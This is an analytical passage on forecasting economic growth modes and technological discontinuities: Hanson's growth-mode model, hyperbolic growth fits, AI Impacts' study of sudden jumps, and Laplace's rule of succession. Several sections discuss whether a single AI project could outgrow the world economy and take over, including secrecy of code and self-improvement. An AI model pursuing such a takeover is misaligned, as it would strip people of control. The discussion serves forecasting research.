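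In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, Hanson expected a doubling time measured in days rather than weeks, as in the May 2000 abstract. He also wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a growth mode this fast. The change from weeks to days is smaller than it seems, because the text of the revision, as Holden Karnofsky quotes it in *A note on historical economic growth*, still has "roughly two weeks or less".

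In June 2008, Hanson presented the argument to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that past transitions had sped up growth between 60 and 250 times, and that an economy doubling every 15 years would therefore soon double every week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range makes sense only if one starts from the fitted doubling time of six years.

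Dates are harder to forecast than speeds. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the CES fit put the next transition in 1996 or 1976, so it was already overdue. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, the date was 2072. Hanson also counted doublings of each mode's own term while it dominated, which gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson tested both curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The four-term sum came close at 35-fold, but the CES version he preferred gave only 22-fold because it placed the arrival of industry around 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was nearly right. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

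This is a good test of the curves but a poor one of the extrapolation, because industry was already well under way by 1900. A better test is what someone in 1700 could have forecast from the two earlier speedups. Dividing the farming doubling time of 909 years by $2^{7.3}$ and $2^{7.9}$ gives 5.8 and 3.8 years. These are close to the fitted 6.3 years, though three or four times too fast compared with the observed 15 years. Either way, the forecast would have been extraordinarily good by the standards of 1700. But the forecaster would have had to think of animal brains as the first member of the category, and Hanson chose them already knowing what came later.

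### The oldest members

Hanson acknowledged that brain growth isn't directly comparable with the other modes, because a bigger brain doesn't obviously mean more output. He included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. This is a better reason to think brains mattered than to expect a fixed ratio between the doubling times of the largest animal brain and the human population.

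Including brain growth, or changing how it is measured, has little effect on the estimated size of the next speedup. Without brains there are still two ratios, 7.9 and 7.2, though that is a very small sample. Using relative brain size, which doubled every 50 million years, changes the ratio for hunting only slightly, to 7.8. These choices affect the estimated timing much more. Under Hanson's first way of counting, the only date still in the future when he wrote comes from brain growth. If relative brain size is the right measure, there were 11 doublings instead of 16, which would make that date decades earlier.

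The figures behind the hunting mode may be badly wrong. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the outline for a graduate class, summarises human history as a rise over 75,000 years from 10,000 foragers to 200 million farmers to 10 billion people today. Hanson dated the population of 10,000 to two million years ago. If there were about 4 million people when farming began, as in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, then on DeLong's figures the population doubled between eight and nine times in 65,000 years, or once every 7,500 years, thirty times as fast as Hanson thought. The halvings in the table would become 12.1, 3.0 and 7.2, and the next doubling time could be anything from about twelve hours to nine months. A course outline can't settle the size of prehistoric populations, but this one comes from the economist whose series Hanson used, and its figures are enough to remove most of the regularity from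 the category.

Hanson has a possible reply in *Testing My Growth Model*, where he admits that the data for animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor" and says that his hypothesis concerns smooth growth in capacity, which rare disasters could stop people from using for a while. On this view, 10,000 foragers might be the survivors of a catastrophe who still had the skills of a larger population. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to check, because population estimates are nearly the only data for the period.

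It is also unclear which events belong in the category. In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, Hanson considers the burst of new tools and art in the Upper Palaeolithic, tens of thousands of years before farming. Humans plainly began to improve their technology faster, but he does not count this as a new mode because the population did not clearly grow faster until farming. This follows from his definition, though a category based on technology would include the burst. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he suggested a still earlier mode, the growth of the universe itself, but called the idea very speculative.

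Some of the regularities Hanson found may be coincidences, since comparing many attributes across only three or four cases will turn up some patterns by chance. *The Great Cycle Rule* lists several regularities. Each transition took much less time than the previous mode's doubling time, and the modes lasted for similar numbers of doublings. The typical size of a social group was thirty for foragers, a thousand for farmers, and a million for industry, each roughly the square of the last.

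### One smooth acceleration

There is a simpler way to read the same history, in which growth has been speeding up all along and there were no separate modes. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 2,000 years of population figures with the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

When $B = 0$, this is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. When $B$ is above zero, growth speeds up as $y$ gets larger, and each doubling takes only $2^{-B}$ times as long as the one before. The solution is a hyperbola,

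$$y = \left[sB\,(t_c - t)\right]^{-1/B}$$

which reaches infinity at the date $t_c$. Von Foerster's group put that date at Friday 13 November 2026.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and while most people live at subsistence, more output means more people. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built on Kremer's work with a model in which random shocks continually hit the economy and affect everything that comes after. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC and estimated $B$ at 0.55, which makes each doubling about 68% as long as the last. If one doubling takes ten years, the next takes about seven, the one after that takes under five, and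 the whole infinite series takes about 32. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047.

He does not think output will become infinite, since that would violate the laws of physics. He suggests that it may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse if growth destroys something it needs. He mainly concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it seem.

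Hanson had tried a hyperbola himself, and it fit badly, with an average error of 10%. But a hyperbola has only three adjustable numbers, while the CES curve has eight: a level and a growth rate for each of three modes, and a power for each of two transitions. The extra numbers make a close fit much less impressive. Hanson also noted that the remaining errors came mainly from fluctuations lasting between 500 and 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors therefore tend to have the same sign, so the 54 data points carry less information than 54 independent ones would.

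Roodman also objects that Hanson's sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, growing at its own steady rate but too small to notice. The model describes growth as a function of the date and doesn't explain how the economy's present state leads to its next one. Hanson's paper partly answers this by suggesting that a growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. This is more believable than industry having existed all along, but the equations he fitted don't include it.

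Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that the historical data mostly could not show whether growth accelerated smoothly or changed suddenly. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he estimated $B$ from population data up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both steady exponential growth and considerable acceleration. Hanson's starting figure of 10,000 people is similarly weak because it rests on genetic evidence. A commenter warned that the "effective population size" geneticists estimate can fall while the actual population rises, for instance when one tribe wipes out and replaces another. Garfinkel agreed that such data probably can't show how the total population grew.

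Garfinkel leaned towards a sudden change, in which the Industrial Revolution removed some barrier to growth. If population drives innovation, it is odd that the revolution began in Britain when China had around thirty times as many people. The causes of growth also seem to differ between eras. Human evolution may have driven much of it among foragers, while farmers gained by clearing land and spreading better crops, and industry could use fossil fuels and organised research. These differences are decent evidence that the growth modes were real. But they also count against Hanson's forecast, because the more the causes of past speedups differed, the less reason there is to treat their sizes as draws from one distribution.

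The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are very noisy, and showed that the evidence for acceleration before industrialization depends heavily on them. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have raised it about 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and output only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives a rise of about a hundredfold, which is plausible, so growth may not have accelerated before industrialization.

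Christiano still thought smooth acceleration was the better starting assumption. A model with more parameters spreads its probability over more possible versions, so each version starts with less. He argued that people take three exponentials seriously only because they have a folk sense that farming and industry were separate revolutions, and that sense rests on the sort of guesswork Garfinkel distrusted. Since 1500, where the data are best, growth has clearly accelerated, and three plain exponentials fit that period terribly. He granted that farming had a clear reason to be abrupt. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and growth jumps once the food they grow becomes a large part of the total.

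Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like two exponentials added together, especially as it spreads unevenly around the world. Crops from the Americas had also given population a one-off boost after 1500. He didn't find the hyperbola's simplicity very persuasive, because he would be surprised if one equation with a few constants could describe ten thousand years of varied history. Both men thought the question was open. The economic historian Anton Howes later pointed out that the gains from any single technology eventually level off, so a smooth curve for the whole economy combines many such gains, one after another.

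Recent growth fits neither model well. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Hanson's fitted values imply about 2.7-fold growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* puts growth per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of a speedup. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano illustrated smooth acceleration with doublings that take five years, then two years, one year and six months, the last ending in June 2043. A reader objected that long-range economic projections show growth slowing.

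The choice between the models matters much more for Hanson's method than for the question of whether growth might speed up greatly this century. Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that both models allow such a speedup, and that the case for it would be somewhat weaker if it had to rely on growth modes. But if growth accelerated smoothly, farming and industry were stretches of one long process, and Hanson's category has no members. One could still forecast faster growth, but would have no past transitions from which to estimate how suddenly it would come or who would gain from it.

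### From a faster economy to a single winner

Hanson used the category to answer that last question in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He wrote that the first to reach a new growth mode had gained less of an advantage with each transition, and offered three possible reasons.

One reason is that fewer generations now fit into a doubling time. If a generation is 25 years, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, farming took 36, and industry takes less than one. If the first group to adopt a new mode keeps its lead for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, early humans had thousands of generations to outbreed everyone else, while British factory owners had less than one. Hanson warned that this reason is sensitive to changes in generation times, and AI could reverse it. If software can copy itself in an hour, a two-week doubling time contains more than 300 generations.

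Hanson thought the other two were more robust. One is that innovations now leak more easily, and the other is that people depend on one another over larger areas than they used to. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal relative to outsiders. This example only partly supports his optimism, because the gains stayed within the region that was already connected.

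Hanson had reduced the category's lessons to three by 2013, when the debate book reprinted *Foom Debate, Again*. Such transitions are very rare, the gains from the last three were spread more equally each time, and all three happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations. He called this a useful but weak guide.

Whether the transitions are rare depends on what they are measured against. Three in two million years is very few, and so is three out of the many dozens of new factors that Hanson thinks have affected growth. But there has been a transition every eight or nine doublings of output, which is why he also thought that another might be overdue. His argument from rarity is therefore a reason to doubt that any particular new factor will cause a transition, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one will happen at all.

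The claim about sharing has some support in the growth data. Hanson reasoned that whatever drives a new growth mode should already be growing at the new speed before the whole economy does. He found that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. From this he tentatively inferred that industry grew out of networks of specialists who exchanged knowledge. This is an interesting coincidence, but other measures of science grow at different speeds. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. With enough measures to choose from, it would be hard not to find a match. The notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, conclude that nobody has a good idea of what made those two periods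 special.

The claim about equality matters most for AI, but it cannot be tested with growth data, because world output is a total and does not show how output is distributed. In Hanson's model, a transition starts when a tiny part of the economy grows much faster than the rest, and ends when that part makes up nearly the whole economy. The growth curve would look the same whether that part was a million farms or a single company.

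To become the single winner, a project that starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity would have to double about 20 more times than everyone else, which would make it as large as the rest of the world combined. If everyone's capacity doubled every two weeks, the project's share would stay at a millionth. If only the project had the new growth mode and the rest of the world stood still, it would catch up in 40 weeks. The same 20 doublings would take 300 years at the speed of industry and 18,000 years at the speed of farming. A company might keep a program secret for 40 weeks, but nobody could have kept farming secret for 18,000 years.

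The extremely fast growth that Hanson forecast would make a takeover easier unless rivals also copied faster. He assumed that they would, since he expected a lead to last for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. But if rivals need a year to catch up whatever the speed of growth, a one-year lead is worth a fifteenth of a doubling in the industrial economy and 26 doublings in the new mode. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* suggested that copying might be slow because a company can keep its AI's code on its own server, whereas competitors could easily study a plough or a steam engine and build their own.

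In early posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, from November 2008, Hanson considered an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools by using them on each other and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team used computers this way, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

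Yudkowsky thought human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not mainly because they differed in how quickly they could use their gains to improve themselves. Better software made Engelbart's programmers somewhat more productive, but it did not change the programmers themselves. Engelbart is only one case, and Hanson chose him because he came closest to the scenario of one project taking over. Even so, his team's failure is more relevant to whether one AI project could take over than the growth rate of the farming economy is, because it is about what a single group did with a head start.

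## Counting sudden jumps across many technologies

Hanson's category included only cases where growth had sped up. AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the University of California, Berkeley, and Yudkowsky's institute, tried to cover both steady progress and sudden jumps by studying single technologies instead of the world economy. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020, puts a pyramid, a steamship, two telegraph cables, the atomic bomb and a ceramic superconductor in one category. They have almost nothing in common except that each pushed some measured quantity far beyond its past trend.

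The group wanted to know whether AI might do the same. Grace explained in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) that the answer affects which other evidence is worth having. If AI advances steadily, researchers can measure its speed and estimate when it will match human abilities, but those measurements are much less informative if it is going to leap. A leap would also make it easier for one developer to get far ahead of everyone else, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about.

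### Measuring a jump

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked for ideas on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They also paid for ideas, and Discover reported bounties of $50 to $500. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a metric they could track over time, such as the pounds of cotton one person can clean in a day. They dropped many suggestions because they could find no data, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

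For each new point in a trend, they calculated how many years of earlier progress it was worth. If a metric rose from $x_0$ to $x_1$ over $T$ years, and had previously been rising by $r$ a year, then

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - T$$

Suppose the metric stood at 600 units, had been growing by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. It gained 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years had passed anyway, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same idea applies to the ratio of the two values:

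$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\ln(x_1/x_0)}{g} - T$$

where $g$ is the previous growth rate. The researchers treated nearly every trend as either a straight line or an exponential, and did not generally search for curves that fitted better.

The researchers recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a discontinuity robust if it clearly departed from an established trend. A line fitted to a few scattered points is only a guess at the trend, so a new record far from that line may not be very surprising.

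The calculation needs at least two earlier points, so it can't handle something with no history. The first scooter of a new brand raised the number of such scooters from zero to one, which by this formula is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) argues that leaving out such cases does little harm, because anything that mattered much would also move a broader metric that already had a history, such as people's ability to turn resources into profit. That is reasonable for most inventions, but the forecaster has to find the right broader metric.

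### The counts

The study found 88 discontinuities. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) and came from ten events, because one event can move several metrics. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, broke the trend in three measures of structure height.

| Event | Year | Metric | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
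| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
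| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

On average, each trend had a large robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, or 0.1% a year. This average gives every trend equal weight, however long its record. When the group pooled the years from all the trends, the rate fell to about 0.02% a year, because a few very long records added thousands of years with poor data and little progress.

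Yet these rare jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. A forecaster who ignored jumps because they are rare would be right about most years but miss much of the progress. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she used to think, though still not that common.

### Where the jumps came from

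The simplest case is the superconductor, a material that carries electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, and it worked below about 4 kelvin, or four degrees above absolute zero. For the next 75 years the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. Then a new class of ceramics broke that limit. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists the first of them at 35 kelvin in 1986 and the next at 93 kelvin in 1987. The record rose 58 kelvin in that one year, which would have taken about 141 years at the old rate.

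Nuclear weapons also drew on new physics. Between about 800 and the 1930s, the energy people could get from a given weight of explosive rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice it. That is two doublings in about 1,100 years, or one every 550 years. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 6,000 years at the earlier rate. That was Grace's first estimate, and the group later settled on about 7,000. If the earlier progress is treated as linear rather than exponential, the same rough figures give about three million years.

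AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of the jump to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei. Many people assume it came from the chain reaction, which starts only once there is enough material. Grace warned in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that this confusion affects arguments about AI. When Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear physics, he meant the moment when a single pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive. The record of explosive power is about a different event, so the 7,000-year figure is no evidence for his comparison.

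Two of the jumps came from technology that had been improving gradually. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the best liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft got faster over the next sixteen years, but those gains did not affect the Atlantic record until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles, so they all showed up in the record at once.

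The intercontinental missile is an even clearer example, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go fast in order to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth and assume the best launch angle, a missile with range $R$ covers ground at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots, at a time when the record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was under 300. The first missile to make the crossing was therefore certain to beat the record by a huge margin, unless aircraft somehow got there first. Grace points out that someone who had been watching rockets improve could have seen this coming. A forecaster who looked only at the Atlantic record could not have.

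### How the curve makes the jump

The *Great Eastern* was an enormous iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest Royal Navy ships because the researchers had no long record for ships in general, and the largest navy ships had been about the same size as the largest civilian ones. The *Great Eastern* had about six times the tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) of any earlier navy ship. The researchers put it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in weight.

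But navy ships had not been growing exponentially. They had been growing faster and faster, in a way that fits

$$\text{tonnage} = (ct + d)^{-1/3}$$

where $t$ is the year and $c$ and $d$ are constants. This is a hyperbola, like the one that von Foerster's group fitted to world population, and it reaches infinity in about 1869. Against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early in one measure and 13 in the other. It could hardly have been earlier, since the curve allows for a ship of any size by 1869. The navy's own ships show eleven discontinuities in tonnage and six in weight on the usual assumptions, and none of more than ten years on the hyperbola.

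The exponential figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how far back one measures the growth. Between 1804 and 1852, the navy's record tonnage grew by about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 210 years early, half of what the group calculated.

The hyperbola fits the old data better, but that doesn't make it a good account of what people should have expected. It failed almost immediately, since it implied that ships would become infinitely large in 1869. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who investigated the case independently, didn't fit a curve. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he noted that no one built a longer ship until 1899, which makes the *Great Eastern* 41 years early. That seems a more sensible size for the jump than either 400 years or 11, though it partly reflects how little demand there was for such a ship. The *Great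 Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cables.

Sempere found the same sensitivity in the record time for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin did it in under two hours in 1961, when the previous record, set by military aircraft, was nearly two days. If progress is measured in hours saved, the record had been falling by about six hours a year and Gagarin was one year early. If it is measured as the percentage of time saved, he was 27.5 years early. The percentage measure is better here, because the trend in hours would soon have predicted a negative travel time.

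### How the metric makes the jump

The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. The fastest ships took over a week, so the cable was much faster for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump in the table is for a 140-character message and would not appear for a long report.

The 7,000-year jump for nuclear weapons also depends on the metric. It is a jump in explosive energy per unit of weight, but armies also care about cost. In 2014 dollars, the group estimated that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The TNT estimate leaves out the rest of the bomb, so conventional weapons cost more than this, but even so there is no sign of a jump in explosive energy per dollar.

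Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered why cost might change more smoothly than power. One theory is that people take up a project as soon as it is worth doing. If costs fall a little each year, someone will start the project before it becomes a spectacular bargain. Grace rejected this explanation for nuclear weapons because even physicists had generally thought them impossible until a few years earlier, so no one had been waiting for the price to fall. The other theory is that people work hardest on the metrics they care about most, and find many small improvements. She guessed that progress is generally smoother on those metrics.

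Cost per ton of TNT is also an imperfect measure of what armies care about, because a nuclear weapon needs one plane where conventional bombing needs a fleet. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost per death, and estimates that nuclear weapons were about as expensive as firebombing during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950. A tenfold fall in five years is fast, so the smooth result holds only for one way of counting the cost and for the first few bombs.

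### Trends that didn't jump

Several famous inventions had little or no visible effect on the trends the researchers checked. American deaths from syphilis fell sharply around the time penicillin arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly too early for penicillin to have caused it. Doctors already had a drug known as the "magic bullet", which worked about as well but was much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the records are poor, and American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it.

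While working on the study, Korzekwa (*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, 2022) often found so much progress just before a celebrated invention that most of the apparent jump vanished. The laser, for instance, followed several other new sources of intense light. He thought this pattern might have arisen only because technology in general was speeding up when most of these inventions appeared.

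Particle accelerators, the capacity of communication cables and chess programs also improved smoothly. The rating of the best chess program had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and the trend was so regular that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out on the graph. The other AI trend in the study was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling pictures. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won by a margin that did much to start the present era of AI, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend. This is weak evidence, since the trend was based on only two years of earlier contests.

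### What the wide category revealed

With 38 trends, the researchers could compare different kinds of metric, which no single case would have allowed. The clearest pattern was that discontinuities were more common in what they called product features. A product feature is a desirable trait of an object people use, but not the main point of it, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. Metrics closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton cleaned per worker, averaged 0.3.

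A likely reason is that someone with enough money can push a single feature very far by sacrificing everything else, so such a jump mostly reflects what somebody wanted and could pay for. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, but its purpose was to frighten people. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and the last, at 146.5 metres, remained the tallest structure for nearly four thousand years. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* concluded that building height "really didn't track underlying tech at all".

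Another possible reason, Grace noted, is that features are easy to measure. A ship's length is in the records, but its overall value to its owner mostly isn't. The study had only three metrics of overall value and found no discontinuities in them, but it might well have missed some.

If the pattern is real, it affects which AI metric to watch. A sudden leap in how much useful work AI can do would be much more surprising than a leap in one narrow skill, which would be fairly ordinary. A leap in useful work is also closer to what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

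The other main pattern is that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 ceramic, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times as fast as before. Grace concluded that people should expect more fast progress after seeing one jump, but she called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

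Part of this link comes from the way the study measures jumps. The metric that went from 600 to 800 in five years may have jumped 200 units in an afternoon, or it may have started growing steadily by 40 units a year, with nobody recording it until the fifth year. The formula gives 95 years in both cases. When records are far apart, any large increase in the growth rate will register as a discontinuity. The difference matters to anyone worried about being caught unprepared by AI, because five years of fast growth would leave much more time to respond than a jump in one afternoon.

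The land speed record shows the opposite problem. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164. The new records came so close together that none was a discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against a single straight line through all the records. When the same data are split into several shorter trends, they contain four such discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

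### How far to trust the counts

The researchers acknowledged that they found many jumps because they were looking for them, and described the 32% as at best an upper bound on how often such trends have a large robust jump. But they may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history.

Sempere tried to correct for the selection in a follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that only a third of those 12 would count as large and robust after a proper investigation, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%.

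An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists in the comments. The group had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had listed seven of those as plausibly big jumps, and the group's measurements had confirmed three. Applying that ratio to his 12 big discontinuities gives about 5 out of 50, or 10%, close to his own guess. Seven cases is a very small sample, and one person made all the initial judgements, but the figure for an ordinary technology is probably much closer to 10% than to 32%.

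The researcher also suspected that broad fields, such as robotics, would show more jumps than narrow products, such as condoms, because a broad field contains many technologies that might jump. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories.

It is also unclear what should count as one member of the category, since people can define as many metrics as they like for any technology. The researchers ruled out contrived metrics, such as the weekly delivery of seltzer to Grace's street, and near copies of metrics they already knew had jumped, but some overlap remained. If we count areas instead of metrics, 9 of the 21 (43%) had a large robust jump. If we also treat the three areas about speed across the Atlantic as one, the figure is 7 of 19 (37%). These differences are small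 compared with the effect of selection. Overlap matters more for the list of ten events, because four of them involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

Gaps in old records cause a different problem. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, most likely because records of the gins in between have not survived. Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of messages across the Atlantic, but there are hardly any earlier crossings to compare it with. The label "robust" is meant to exclude such cases, and applying it removed 25 of the 39 large discontinuities.

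A researcher decided by eye which jumps to keep. The list included the Paris Gun, which was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude, but not an 1803 balloon flight that was 1,693 years ahead. That is defensible if the trend was much clearer by 1918, but someone else might have chosen differently. Sempere thought the label excluded too much. He was astonished that it left out the fall in book prices after the printing press, which the group had excluded because earlier prices were too uncertain to establish a trend. Grace expected further work to correct many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

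Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the question was badly framed, because with enough archives and hindsight one can find some variable that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval, including the Industrial Revolution. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years without knowing what it would lead to. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people who had to react to it, and gave the example of how European ships looked to the Aztecs. This is a fair point about what matters, but suddenness in this sense would be much harder to count. Sempere replied that he had classed rapid wartime progress, such as radar, as a discontinuity even though it came in several steps.

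### What the researchers concluded about AI

The group wrote *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* when it had verified only about five jumps. It started from a very low base rate and asked whether AI was likely to be an exception. It considered around ten arguments and found none convincing. One was that AI will improve itself in a feedback loop. The group answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so someone would have to show why this one is unusual. Another was that once one advanced AI exists, people can copy it onto millions of computers. But that is true of all software, and a new program normally replaces copies of one that was only slightly worse, so copying would enlarge a jump that had already happened but wouldn't cause one.

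The group called this an open question and noted that many thinkers disagreed. The finished study weakens the group's starting point, since large jumps turned out to be more common than the group had assumed. It doesn't affect the replies to particular arguments, which depend on how AI works and not on how often other technologies jumped. Estimating a probability for AI from these counts requires further assumptions.

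Korzekwa drew a different lesson, about what tends to happen around a major advance. The first version is usually terrible. Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland, and the first transatlantic cable failed within weeks. The technology then often improves very fast, and experts disagree about what will work until something does. If AI follows the same course, a dangerous new ability would first appear in a system too poor to do much with it, which would give some warning, though perhaps a short one.

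Korzekwa thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns was mostly wrong. The clearest exception he knew of was the first nuclear weapon, which was devastating from the start. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable bomb quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its scientists solved the practical problems before they tested anything. He thought a multi-billion-dollar government effort could do the same with AI.

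## Turning a handful of cases into a probability

Counting the cases in a category is not enough to produce a forecast. If an event happened in both of two past cases, its frequency is 100%, but nobody should be certain it will happen in a third. If it has never happened, its frequency is zero, and a forecaster who used that figure would rule out everything unprecedented.

### The rule of succession

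The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with both problems by treating the chance of success as unknown. By his rule of succession, someone who has seen $s$ successes in $n$ trials should put the chance of success on the next trial at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

To see why, imagine a ball that rolls to a random spot on a long table and stays there as a marker. Each trial rolls another ball, which counts as a success if it stops to the left of the marker. The forecaster can't see the table, so at first every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ trials, $n+1$ balls, including the marker, divide the table into $n+2$ gaps. For someone who knows only how many balls stopped on each side of the marker, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. If $s$ balls stopped to the left of the marker, then $s+1$ of the $n+2$ gaps are also to its left.

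Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread fairly widely, as they had with farming and industry. Counting those two cases as two successes in two trials gives a probability of 3/4. Adding the arrival of humans, whose gains did not spread, makes it two successes in three trials and lowers the probability to 3/5.

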